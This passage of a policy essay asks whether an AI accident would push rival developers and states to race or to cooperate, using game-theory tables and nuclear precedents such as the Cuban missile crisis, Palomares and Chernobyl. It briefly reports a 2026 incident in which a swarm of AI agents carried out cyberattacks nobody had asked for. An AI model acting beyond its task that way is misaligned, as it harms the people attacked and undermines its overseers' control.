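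(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

The table gives this threshold when I is 10.

| Cost of ruin, D | Player thinks itself safer (0.6 against 0.5) | Player thinks both equally safe (0.6 each) | Player thinks itself less safe (0.4 against 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
| 50 | 8.3 | 16.7 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 16.7 | 50 |

Suppose the prize is worth 10, and the player gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's 50 per cent. If D is 25, the player expects to lose 14 by going first and 12.5 by following, so it waits. If an accident then convinces it that D is 50, it expects to lose 24 by going first and 25 by following, so it deploys. If D were 100, it would deploy a system that earned nothing, just to stop its rival from deploying one.

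This is the opposite of what a frightened public would expect, and the effect is larger if the accident happened in the rival's laboratory. If that accident lowered π_rival to 0.4, the threshold would fall to zero at a D of only 50.

Both players can also hold this view at once. Each could give its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and the other's a 50 per cent chance, although at most one of them can be right about whose is safer. Each would then rush and see the other's rush as confirmation that its rival was reckless.

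Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Will there be warning shots?* that companies might respond similarly to a terrorist attack with an AI-made biological weapon. The companies might say that the real risk had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must rush ahead to build an AI that could defend against pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares hope this is too cynical, but the belief behind the companies' argument is common and not obviously wrong. Amodei, for example, expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

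### When the argument is sound

The saviour premium shrinks if there is some chance, q, that the rival would also hold back. If a player gives its own system a 60 per cent chance of being safe and the rival's a 50 per cent chance, deploying carries a 40 per cent risk of ruin. Waiting carries a risk of 50 per cent multiplied by 1 − q. Waiting is therefore less risky when q is above 20 per cent, and a more frightening accident is then a reason to wait.

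The threshold depends on the size of the safety gap. If the player's own system had only a 5 per cent chance of causing ruin, against 50 per cent for the rival's, waiting would be less risky only if q were above 90 per cent. So the argument is strong for an actor that really is ten times safer than a rival nobody is likely to stop, but weak for one that is slightly safer than a rival who might be open to a deal.

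Katzke and Futerman give an example that also counts the danger of domination. The US government is hypothetically about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, and it considers that outcome as bad as extinction, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares above all about its own survival would build, because that is the smaller risk.

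An accident could push these numbers either way. If it raised the American estimate of losing control to 25 per cent, the same government would stop. It would also stop if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent. But if the accident convinced Washington that Beijing was about to launch a crash programme, the chance of a Chinese project might rise to 60 per cent, and the case for building would be much stronger.

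### Whether the rival would build it anyway

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race regardless. They argue that such certainty is unrealistic, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do so. In 2025, they saw little government investment in the most advanced systems, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models that anyone could download, conditions they thought unlikely in a real race.

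Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoff tables show how much depends on influencing the rival. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They first cut the value of a mutual race to 1 because of the dangers, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does. Then they cut the value of racing alone to 3, because the first country to build AGI might not gain enough of a lead to dominate the others.

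They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in a strict sense. On these numbers, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and it loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back. The case against racing therefore has to rest on factors outside the table, such as the chance that one country's restraint will encourage the other's and the extra benefits of cooperation. They also mention, but don't include in the table, that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival.

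Defenders of the argument can reasonably answer that China is not the only possible builder of powerful AI. Amodei writes that a sizable number of actors can build it and that stopping or pausing its development is infeasible. Bauschard (2026), a critic of the argument, agrees in *The Race to What?* that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to make every other source of national power irrelevant. It is harder to be confident that a country would control the AI it builds when that AI is more powerful.

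### Whether the careful actor would stay careful

Whether one developer is safer than another depends partly on circumstances. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies saying that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Such policies are understandable, but a safety advantage that disappears when a reckless rival gets close cannot justify racing against that rival.

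Racing may also leave less time for safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems before the next one replaces it. Much safety research also tests whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping when it is.

The usual reply is that safety researchers need the most advanced systems, because methods that work on weak AI may fail on strong AI, and because strong AI may help with the research. Amodei used to find this a convincing argument against slowing down. He compares slowing AI in 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the reply was a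 better defence of racing in 2023 than it is now.

### Whether a lead buys time

Aschenbrenner's plan needs a lead large enough to leave time for safety. Katzke and Futerman argue that this lead would be hard to keep. If a rival can steal the leader's research or its model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI system, the rival will stay close behind. If it can't, it is more likely to attack the leader's project. A rival that believes it can still win has less reason to attack, but then the race is close and leaves no spare time for safety.

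*Triple Risk* adds that the plan assumes the United States could build superintelligence without China starting a war, and could then intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences. The plan also assumes the American government would use its lead to make AI safe. According to the paper, there is little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would be aligned, meaning its goals match human ones.

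Defenders of this argument can point out that a war over data centres is rather unlikely, and *Triple Risk* gives some of the reasons. Politicians tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over something that looks harmless. These are good reasons today, but a rival's project would no longer look harmless after an AI system had blacked out half a country. An accident could therefore weaken this defence when it was most needed.

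Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Brundage, defends speed in another way. She thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell what their rivals have and may assume the worst. A slow, fragmented path could also produce many secret "almost-AGIs" that fail in unpredictable ways. But she assumes that governments can see roughly how fast their rivals are moving, through published test results or computing power in use. A government that had just had an embarrassing accident might well publish less.

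A safer developer could also make its rival safer. *Triple Risk* gives a Cold War example, in which the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If a careful AI developer shared its safety methods and raised its rival's chance of a safe system from 50 to 60 per cent, the saviour premium would disappear. At a D of 50, the threshold for deploying first would double from 8.3 to 16.7. The same methods might also help the rival move faster, so a government that mainly feared domination would hesitate to share them.

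### When the accident happens to the careful actor

An actor that has an accident in its own laboratory should become less confident that it is the safe one. In the last column of the table, the player's confidence in its own system has fallen from 60 to 40 per cent, while its view of the rival is unchanged. The premium is now negative, so the worse ruin would be, the longer the player waits.

Actors that have an accident may call it bad luck, or reason that if it could happen to them, their careless rivals must be even more dangerous. Amodei responded better to a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He wrote that it would be a mistake to treat it as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He wanted every leading developer to act as if it had happened to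 them, and he proposed that the industry slow down.

He did not apply this modesty to competition between states. His plan aims to buy time without giving up the American lead, and *Part 2* combines safety talks with China and continued export controls. This is consistent if he mainly fears Chinese domination, because an accident at an American company is not evidence of how China would use a system that worked.

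Amodei's critics doubt that the careful actor can be trusted to judge itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), by a freelance policy adviser in The Straits Times, objects that Amodei's essay calls China "authoritarian" and a "grave danger" while asking for its cooperation. It cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more resistant to working with them against common threats. The study concerned the public, not leaders, but it suggests that a government which justified its programme by calling its rival reckless could make it harder to win public support for an agreement.

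### The anthrax letters

In the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, the danger apparently came from the side that thought itself responsible. That September and October, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The FBI traced the spores to the army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines there, had acted alone. Investigators suggested that he had wanted to revive interest in a struggling vaccine programme. Ivins died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later judged that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

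Long before the FBI blamed an insider for the 2001 anthrax attacks, the US government had greatly expanded its work on dangerous pathogens. The main federal institute for infectious disease research spent about $50 million on biodefence in 2001 and more than $1.5 billion a year by 2004. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It warned that each laboratory carries some risk, so the total risk had grown with their number. After the FBI's finding, the government tightened staff checks but did not cut the programme back to its 2001 size.

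The anthrax letters came a week after the attacks of 11 September, so they were not the only cause of the expansion. The United States had already rejected a draft system for verifying the international ban on biological weapons in July 2001, and it did not change its position after the letters. Although no rival power was about to win a race to make anthrax, fear of what somebody else might do was enough to multiply the number of people and laboratories handling such germs.

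## The Cuban missile crisis and other nuclear near-misses

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came closer to nuclear war than ever before. Within ten months they had signed two agreements to reduce nuclear dangers, but both also went on building nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union greatly sped up its production of long-range missiles. The crisis therefore seems a mixed precedent for the hope that an AI disaster would make Washington and Beijing cooperate.

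### October 1962

Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had boasted about his rockets for years but had few that could reach the United States. The US Air Force's intelligence chief predicted that the Soviet Union would have fifty intercontinental missiles by mid-1960. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, it had four. Putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba would let Khrushchev threaten American cities much sooner than building more intercontinental ones, and in the summer of 1962 he began shipping them there in secret. Air Force Magazine (2012) quotes him assuring Che Guevara that there would be "no big reaction from the US side".

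American spy planes photographed the missile sites in mid-October, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade of Cuba. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, considers the evening of 27 October the most dangerous moment. The missile bases were rapidly becoming operational, an American spy plane had been shot down that afternoon, killing its pilot, and Kennedy was under growing pressure to order an air strike or an invasion. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

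Nye (2012) puts the American advantage in nuclear weapons at 17 to 1, which is roughly the ratio of weapons that could reach the other country. Counting every warhead, the ratio was about 8 to 1. The risk that even one or two Soviet missiles would hit an American city still deterred Kennedy from attacking the missile sites first. Both leaders also feared losing control of events. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that they should not pull on a rope in which they had tied "the knot of war".

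Even Kennedy's former advisers disagreed about how close war had come. When Nye and other scholars met them in 1987, Robert McNamara, the former secretary of defense, said he had become more cautious as the crisis went on. Douglas Dillon, the former Treasury secretary, had thought the risk of nuclear war was almost zero.

A leader frightened by the crisis of October 1962 could decide never to get into such a confrontation again, and also never to be the weaker side if one did occur. The Soviet government acted on both decisions.

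### The hotline and the test ban

During the crisis, an urgent letter between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. Miller's *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020) describes leaders on both sides as chastened by the near-miss and wanting to handle the next crisis better. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, Kennedy proposed a direct link immediately afterwards and Khrushchev accepted. Their governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963.

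The hotline, a teleprinter link, had its first serious use in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading toward the area. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have misread the purpose of the flights.

Rivals give up very little by installing a hotline, and each gains from being able to explain itself in an emergency, however many weapons it has. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in 2026 is attractive for the same reason. The economist Thomas Schelling and others had recommended a hotline before the missile crisis, and the American and Soviet governments could have installed one years earlier, but the crisis made them want it.

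Ten days before the hotline agreement, Kennedy said in a speech at American University that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that leave an adversary to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". He also announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries held back too, a promise the Soviet Union could check for itself. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents, Khrushchev called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

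On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space. ADST (2016), an oral history project about American diplomacy, points out that the Moscow talks that produced the treaty had opened only 21 days earlier, after nearly a decade of deliberation. The treaty did a lot of good. Burr and Montford cite a government study which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

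The treaty still allowed underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections. Instruments could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so American officials wanted to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. After the crisis they asked for eight to ten visits a year, and Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. Khrushchev had hinted at two or three but would not go higher, and he told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspections wanted to bring in spies. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

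Although both leaders had just feared a nuclear war, they could not resolve a difference of two or three inspection visits a year. Part of their dispute arose because American analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that no one discovered the error for several years.

Tests in the air, the sea and space were much easier to detect from abroad than underground tests, so each side could monitor the other without sending inspectors. The crisis made possible an agreement that needed little trust, but it did not create the trust needed for a complete ban. An agreement to limit AI development might likewise have to begin with what each government could check for itself.

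### The weapons both sides went on building

Documents published by the Wilson Center show that Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, negotiated the details of the settlement with the American officials John McCloy and Adlai Stevenson. Kuznetsov reportedly warned McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. The remark comes from American recollections, but a Soviet diplomat remembered something similar.

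That diplomat was Arkady Shevchenko, who defected in 1978. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, an extract from his memoir, he recalls the usually calm Kuznetsov declaring that his country would "never tolerate such humiliation" again. According to Shevchenko, the crisis settled an argument in Moscow in favour of the military, which wanted more and better long-range weapons. He says anyone who objected was sure to hear "Remember Cuba?"

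The table gives approximate numbers. The American warhead totals come from declassified records and the Soviet ones from Western estimates.

| | 1962 | 1969 | 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American warheads | 25,500 | 27,600 | 24,100 |
| Soviet warheads | 3,300 | 10,700 | 27,900 |
| American intercontinental missiles | 180 | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| Soviet intercontinental missiles | 40 | 1,050 | 1,400 |

The American arsenal also grew after the crisis, peaking at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, though the Foreign Service Journal (2020) gives 32,000 for the mid-1960s. The total later fell as the United States retired older short-range weapons, but the number of warheads on its long-range forces roughly doubled during the 1970s.

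This build-up began before the crisis. Soviet engineers were already developing larger missiles in 1962, and the Kennedy administration had ordered hundreds of new missiles in 1961. Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba because he was behind the United States. Without the crisis he would surely have built more, though perhaps not so many or so quickly. Shevchenko's account is better evidence of how officials won arguments than of what would have happened otherwise.

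Nuclear testing also continued. Six months after the crisis, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, still argued that only an energetic programme of tests "in all environments" could secure superiority. They accepted the Limited Test Ban Treaty on several conditions, including a vigorous programme of underground tests. The United States carried out 385 weapons tests in the decade after the treaty, up from 268 in the decade before, while the Soviet total fell from 218 to 157. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* notes that underground testing went on for three more decades.

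The crisis made leaders more afraid of war, but it also gave the weaker side another reason to arm. Being the only one to hold back looked even worse to Moscow than before, because Soviet officials now vividly remembered what they had lost through weakness. Like blame in the invented blackout example, the crisis raised the amount of trust a state would need before it could safely stop building weapons.

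Kennedy's promise to remove the missiles from Turkey stayed secret for years, so the outcome looked to the American public like a victory for firmness. Voters and generals who believed that superior force had made Khrushchev back down had good reason to want more military power.

### Whether the agreements would have come anyway

Many accounts credit the Cuban missile crisis with teaching both governments lasting lessons. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, Nye (1987) looks for such learning in five areas and finds a different degree of it in each: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other countries, the stability of the arms race, and the structure of each side's forces. He distinguishes simple learning, in which a government finds a better means to the same end, from complex learning, in which it reconsiders the end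 itself.

A hotline is a good example of simple learning, because a government can want one without changing its larger aims. A decision to accept fewer weapons than the armed forces thought necessary would have been stronger evidence of complex learning. Before 1972, the American and Soviet governments made much more progress on controlling weapons and stopping other countries from getting them than on limiting their own arsenals.

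*Back from the Brink* (Weil, 2011), an undergraduate thesis, applies theories of learning to Khrushchev and compares them with explanations based on the nuclear balance, the Soviet quarrel with China and domestic politics. It concludes that leaders are most likely to reconsider their beliefs after a formative event like the missile crisis. This is plausible for Khrushchev, who had himself taken the gamble of putting missiles in Cuba.

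An essay in The New York Review of Books argues instead that Khrushchev accepted Kennedy's treaty to relieve the same pressures that had led him to put missiles in Cuba. The Soviets had insisted for five years on banning every kind of test, but according to the essay, Khrushchev gave way on this as he had over Cuba.

The history of the test ban is also a reason to doubt that the crisis deserves most of the credit, because the campaign for a ban grew out of an accident eight years before it. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, an American hydrogen bomb in the Pacific exploded with a force of 15 megatons, when its designers had expected about 8. Fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation exposure contributed to the death of one of them.

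The accident caused outrage around the world, but it did not make the American government want fewer weapons. President Eisenhower told his advisers that May that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and he considered a pause in testing to put the Russians in an awkward position. A military study of the explosion concluded that fallout was one of the main ways such a weapon could kill people. The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958.

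But continued public anger pushed the three governments to stop testing in late 1958 while they negotiated. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed on much of a treaty. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, which ended the chance of a deal at that month's summit. Khrushchev resumed testing in 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. Two earlier crises between the same rivals had set the negotiations back.

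The United States had proposed a limited nuclear test ban in 1959, in 1961 and again in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev kept rejecting one until late spring 1963, more than half a year after the crisis. The fright probably helped change his mind, but he had other reasons too. The treaty might make it harder for West Germany to get nuclear weapons, and it would isolate China, whose leaders were attacking him as soft on the West.

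Kennedy also wanted to stop China from getting the bomb. He told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviets about joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. A shared wish to keep a third country out of the competition thus helped bring the rivals together. China refused to sign the treaty and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Chinese experts had advised their government that the treaty would barely constrain the three countries that had negotiated it, because they had already done many atmospheric tests.

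*The Option Space*, a blog on AI governance, argues that the hotline and the test ban became "scaffolding" for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which committed most countries never to acquire nuclear weapons, and for the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missiles. The test ban did give diplomats from both sides practice in reaching an agreement. But the later agreements did not necessarily depend on the earlier ones, and there is another good explanation for the missile talks.

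In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that both countries freeze their numbers of long-range missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union refused, since a freeze would have kept it far behind. It agreed to missile talks only in 1968, when it was about to catch up. SALT I, signed ten years after the crisis, allowed the Soviet Union about 1,600 intercontinental missiles and the United States 1,054, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. By then there were thousands more warheads than in 1962. If the crisis helped to bring about SALT I, it may have done so partly by speeding up the Soviet build-up that made a deal acceptable to Moscow.

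*The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty* (Mastny, 2008) examines whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a general easing of tension. Khrushchev had wanted to combine it with a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, but the American negotiator, Harriman, and his British colleague gave the idea only token support. One student, commenting on *An Abstract of Vojtech Masny's "The 1963 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty"* (2016), concluded that Khrushchev mainly wanted to repair his reputation after the Cuban missile crisis and that the Americans should have pressed him for a complete test ban.

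This reading implies that the crisis created an opportunity that the governments missed. However, Khrushchev never agreed to more than about three inspections a year, which was fewer than Kennedy would accept, and the Joint Chiefs could have defeated any treaty in the Senate by testifying against it. A more ambitious American offer might have improved the atmosphere, but it is hard to see how it would have solved these two problems.

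The case that the crisis led to cooperation is therefore strongest for the hotline, fairly good for the timing of the test ban and weak for the later limits on missiles. Someone had already proposed each of these measures, or something close to it, and the crisis helped mainly where a government could accept the proposal without weakening itself.

### Near-misses that leaders did not know about

Kennedy and Khrushchev could learn only from the dangers they knew about. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba and dropped practice depth charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a torpedo with a nuclear warhead of about 10 kilotons. By some accounts, its captain believed war had started and prepared to fire the torpedo, but Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, talked him out of it. By other accounts, the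 danger was smaller.

The story became widely known only at a conference in Havana in 2002, and Hellman (2022) notes that the world took forty years to learn what the submarines carried. The incident therefore played no part in the hotline talks, the test ban or Kennedy's speech. Arkhipov's superiors knew more, but crew members later recalled that some of those superiors were mainly angry that the submarines had let the Americans force them to the surface.

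The Americans also did not know that nuclear warheads had reached Cuba, including short-range ones meant to repel an invasion. McNamara learned this only in the 1990s, long after he had left office. Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* quotes his reaction that the world had come "within a hair breadth of nuclear war".

The sociologist Glaeser (2025) similarly finds that each leader misunderstood the other's situation. Moving military units out of their peacetime routines made it seriously difficult for both governments to command them, yet each leader thought the other side was still in control. Kennedy and Khrushchev feared accidents in general, but neither knew how many had nearly happened.

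If Kennedy had heard about the torpedo in November 1962, he might have pushed harder for safeguards against unauthorised launches, or he might have concluded that the Soviets had lied to him again. But a near-miss can't change a government's goals or beliefs if the government doesn't know about it, so a near-miss inside a secret AI programme would not warn a rival either.

A state can also fail to see that its rival is afraid. In November 1983, NATO ran an exercise called Able Archer 83 to practise the procedures for launching nuclear weapons. Relations were already terrible, and some Soviet intelligence officers suspected the exercise might be cover for a real attack. The Soviet military put some aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. A secret American review from 1990, released in 2015, concluded that the United States might inadvertently have placed relations with the Soviet Union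 "on a hair trigger".

Some historians argue that the episode helped change President Reagan's view of Soviet leaders, whom he came to see as frightened as well as hostile. A week after the exercise, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that somebody ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one. In January 1984 he gave a much more conciliatory speech.

Others doubt how much the exercise mattered. The historian Simon Miles argues that Soviet leaders never really expected an attack. Reagan had also recently watched *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war that depressed him, and received a briefing on American war plans. His advisers were already working on a softer policy. It's also unclear how much he knew about the Soviet alert when he wrote the diary entry.

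The arms competition continued. That same month the first new American medium-range missiles arrived in West Germany, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on such weapons. A treaty abolished these missiles in 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and the Chernobyl disaster had strengthened his fear of nuclear war.

### Accidents with nuclear weapons

The closest parallels to an AI accident are nuclear weapons accidents that happened without any confrontation. On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a refuelling plane above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Seven airmen died and four hydrogen bombs fell. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the ordinary explosives in two went off and scattered plutonium over farmland. Another bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy took almost three months to recover it.

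On 21 January 1968 a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. One crew member died, and the explosion again spread plutonium. Bombers flew near Thule partly to watch its radar station, which would have given early warning of a Soviet missile attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that if an accidental nuclear explosion there had destroyed both the radar and the bomber, American commanders might have thought the Soviet Union had attacked. That mistake could have led to a worse outcome than the accident itself.

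The accidents at Palomares and Thule happened because the United States kept bombers armed with nuclear weapons in the air around the clock. After Palomares, Spain refused to let these flights cross its territory, and the Air Force cut their number. After Thule, the Air Force stopped carrying nuclear weapons on the flights. This was a real change, but the United States gave up little by making it. McNamara had already wanted to end the flights because they were expensive and because missiles in silos and submarines could now survive a surprise attack.

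American officials also tightened warhead safety standards. In 1968 they set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a weapon would produce a nuclear explosion in an accident such as a crash or fire. These lessons were narrow but good, and they may have prevented a catastrophe.

Neither accident immediately led to an agreement with Moscow. One came only after the SALT talks began in 1969 and gave the two sides a regular place to discuss such dangers. On 30 September 1971 they signed an agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war. Each promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches, to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war, and to give notice of any missile test that would leave its territory in the other's direction.

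The agreement addressed the danger Sagan described, because a government that had just lost a radar station could now expect an explanation. On the same day, the two countries agreed to move the hotline to satellites. Neither agreement limited any weapon. Six months earlier, the United States had sent to sea its first submarine armed with Poseidon missiles, each of which could carry ten or more warheads.

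## Chernobyl and the limits of the cooperation that followed

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded during a safety test. It burned for about ten days and scattered radioactive material over much of Europe. World leaders took notice, as Hinton expects them to after an AI Chernobyl. Five months later, governments from both sides of the Cold War adopted two binding treaties on nuclear accidents. But the treaties dealt with warnings and help after an accident, and each government could still decide how safely to run its reactors.

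### From the explosion to the treaties

Soviet leaders did not at first understand what had happened. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection of declassified records, includes the first official report to the Politburo, the committee that ran the country. In it, officials claimed that firefighters had put out the fire by 3:30 that morning and that nobody needed to leave the nearby town of Pripyat. By 28 April the leaders knew the accident was more serious, but they had told the rest of the country nothing. At that day's meeting, according to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Emergency Session of the Politburo* (1986), they heard that radiation near the reactor had reached 1,000 roentgens, a level at which an hour's exposure is fatal, and that about 40,000 of Pripyat's 45,000 people had left.

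That same morning, workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, detected abnormally high radiation. Swedish diplomats pressed Moscow for an explanation, and that evening the Soviet news agency TASS admitted the accident in a few sentences. The Cipher Brief notes that TASS followed this with a list of American nuclear mishaps.

Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not speak publicly about the accident until 14 May, when he told television viewers that 299 people were in hospital with radiation sickness. Two days earlier, a secret Politburo count had put the number in hospital at more than 10,000, including 345 with symptoms of radiation sickness. The health ministry had also raised the permitted radiation dose for the population tenfold. Gorbachev (2006) denied any deliberate deception and said the leaders themselves had no information for a day and a half.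 The records support his account of the first day, but not his denial of deception in the weeks that followed.

The Soviet government became much more open that summer. On 25 August a delegation led by the chemist Valery Legasov began several days of meetings in Vienna at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-affiliated body that promotes and monitors civil nuclear energy. The delegation gave foreign experts a long and unusually frank account of the accident, though it put most of the blame on the operators. On 26 September the agency's member states adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents and another on assistance.

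### Why governments agreed so quickly

The fallout from Chernobyl harmed other countries, but it also let their scientists establish the source without Soviet help. Their instruments measured the radiation, the mix of radioactive substances pointed to a damaged reactor rather than a bomb, and the winds had come from the western Soviet Union. Moscow therefore could not credibly blame anyone else. An AI failure that spread through computer networks might be much harder to trace.

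An earlier accident shows how much the fallout mattered. In March 1979, equipment failures and operator errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. About 140,000 people left the area, but very little radiation escaped. The Option Space recounts that foreign governments sent observers and reviewed their own rules, but saw the accident as an American problem that did not call for a treaty.

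After Three Mile Island, IAEA experts wrote guidelines on reporting accidents that could affect other countries and on sending help. The agency published them in 1984 and 1985, but they were not binding. After Chernobyl, governments sought a binding agreement. On 5 May 1986 the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Tokyo and called for a convention. In their statement, published by the Reagan Library (1986), they proposed "moving forward from the relevant IAEA guidelines". Nine days later Gorbachev proposed an international system for reporting accidents and a special conference in Vienna.

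The Option Space argues that the conventions would probably have taken years if the IAEA had not existed. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, but it might have refused to attend a conference called by Western governments. It was excluded from the Western countries' main economic organisation, and any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have used its veto there.

The accident did much to bring about the conventions, because within weeks governments that had been content with voluntary guidelines wanted binding rules. But like the hotline, a promise to warn neighbours about fallout they will detect anyway requires very little of a government, so the two blocs could agree on it without much trust.

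Gorbachev asked for more cooperation than followed the accident. In a letter to Margaret Thatcher at the end of May, the *Message of the General Secretary of the CPSU Central Committee* (1986), he urged states to start creating "an international regime of safe development of nuclear power engineering" without delay. He may not have wanted foreigners to judge Soviet reactors, but the G7 leaders had already declared that each country was fully responsible for the safety of its own.

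### What the conventions required

The first treaty, the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986), requires a state to "forthwith notify" any country that an accident may affect, directly or through the IAEA. The state must then supply what it knows about the cause, the release of radioactive material and the weather. The duty applies only if the material has crossed a border, or may cross one, in an amount that could matter to another country's safety, so it probably would not have covered Three Mile Island. The convention does not define that amount, so in practice the government that has had the accident is the first to judge whether it must notify anyone.

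The convention's duty to notify covers nuclear reactors "wherever located", including those on warships, as well as fuel plants, waste stores and shipments of radioactive material. It does not cover nuclear weapons, though under Article 3 states "may notify" others of accidents outside the duty. The five recognised nuclear powers announced that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. If the convention had existed in the 1960s, the United States would not have had to report the plutonium it scattered at Palomares and Thule. No inspectors check whether governments comply, and a state can leave the treaty with a year's notice.

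The convention on assistance is also limited. A country that has had an accident may ask for help, and a government that receives the request must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, but it does not have to help. Neither convention sets rules for building or running a reactor.

Soviet behaviour nevertheless changed. In August 1985 the reactor of a Soviet submarine had exploded during refuelling near Vladivostok, killing ten people, and the government had kept the accident secret. On 3 October 1986 leaking missile fuel exploded aboard another submarine, K-219, which was carrying 16 ballistic missiles in the Atlantic north of Bermuda. This time, according to the National Security Archive (2016), the Soviet government contacted the Americans, issued a public statement and received offers of help.

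The notification convention had not yet taken effect and did not cover missiles. Gorbachev had other reasons to be open, since the 1971 agreement on accidental nuclear war already obliged Moscow to report some weapons accidents to Washington, and he was due to meet Reagan a week later. Still, Moscow was far more open than it had been in 1985, which gave American officials some reason to take Soviet warnings more seriously.

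### Safety checks that depend on trust

Some of the closest checks on reactors came from the companies that ran them. In December 1979, after Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors visit every plant and compare its performance with that of other plants in the industry. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because the companies believed another serious accident anywhere would damage all of them. They also knew the federal regulator would step in if they failed to police themselves.

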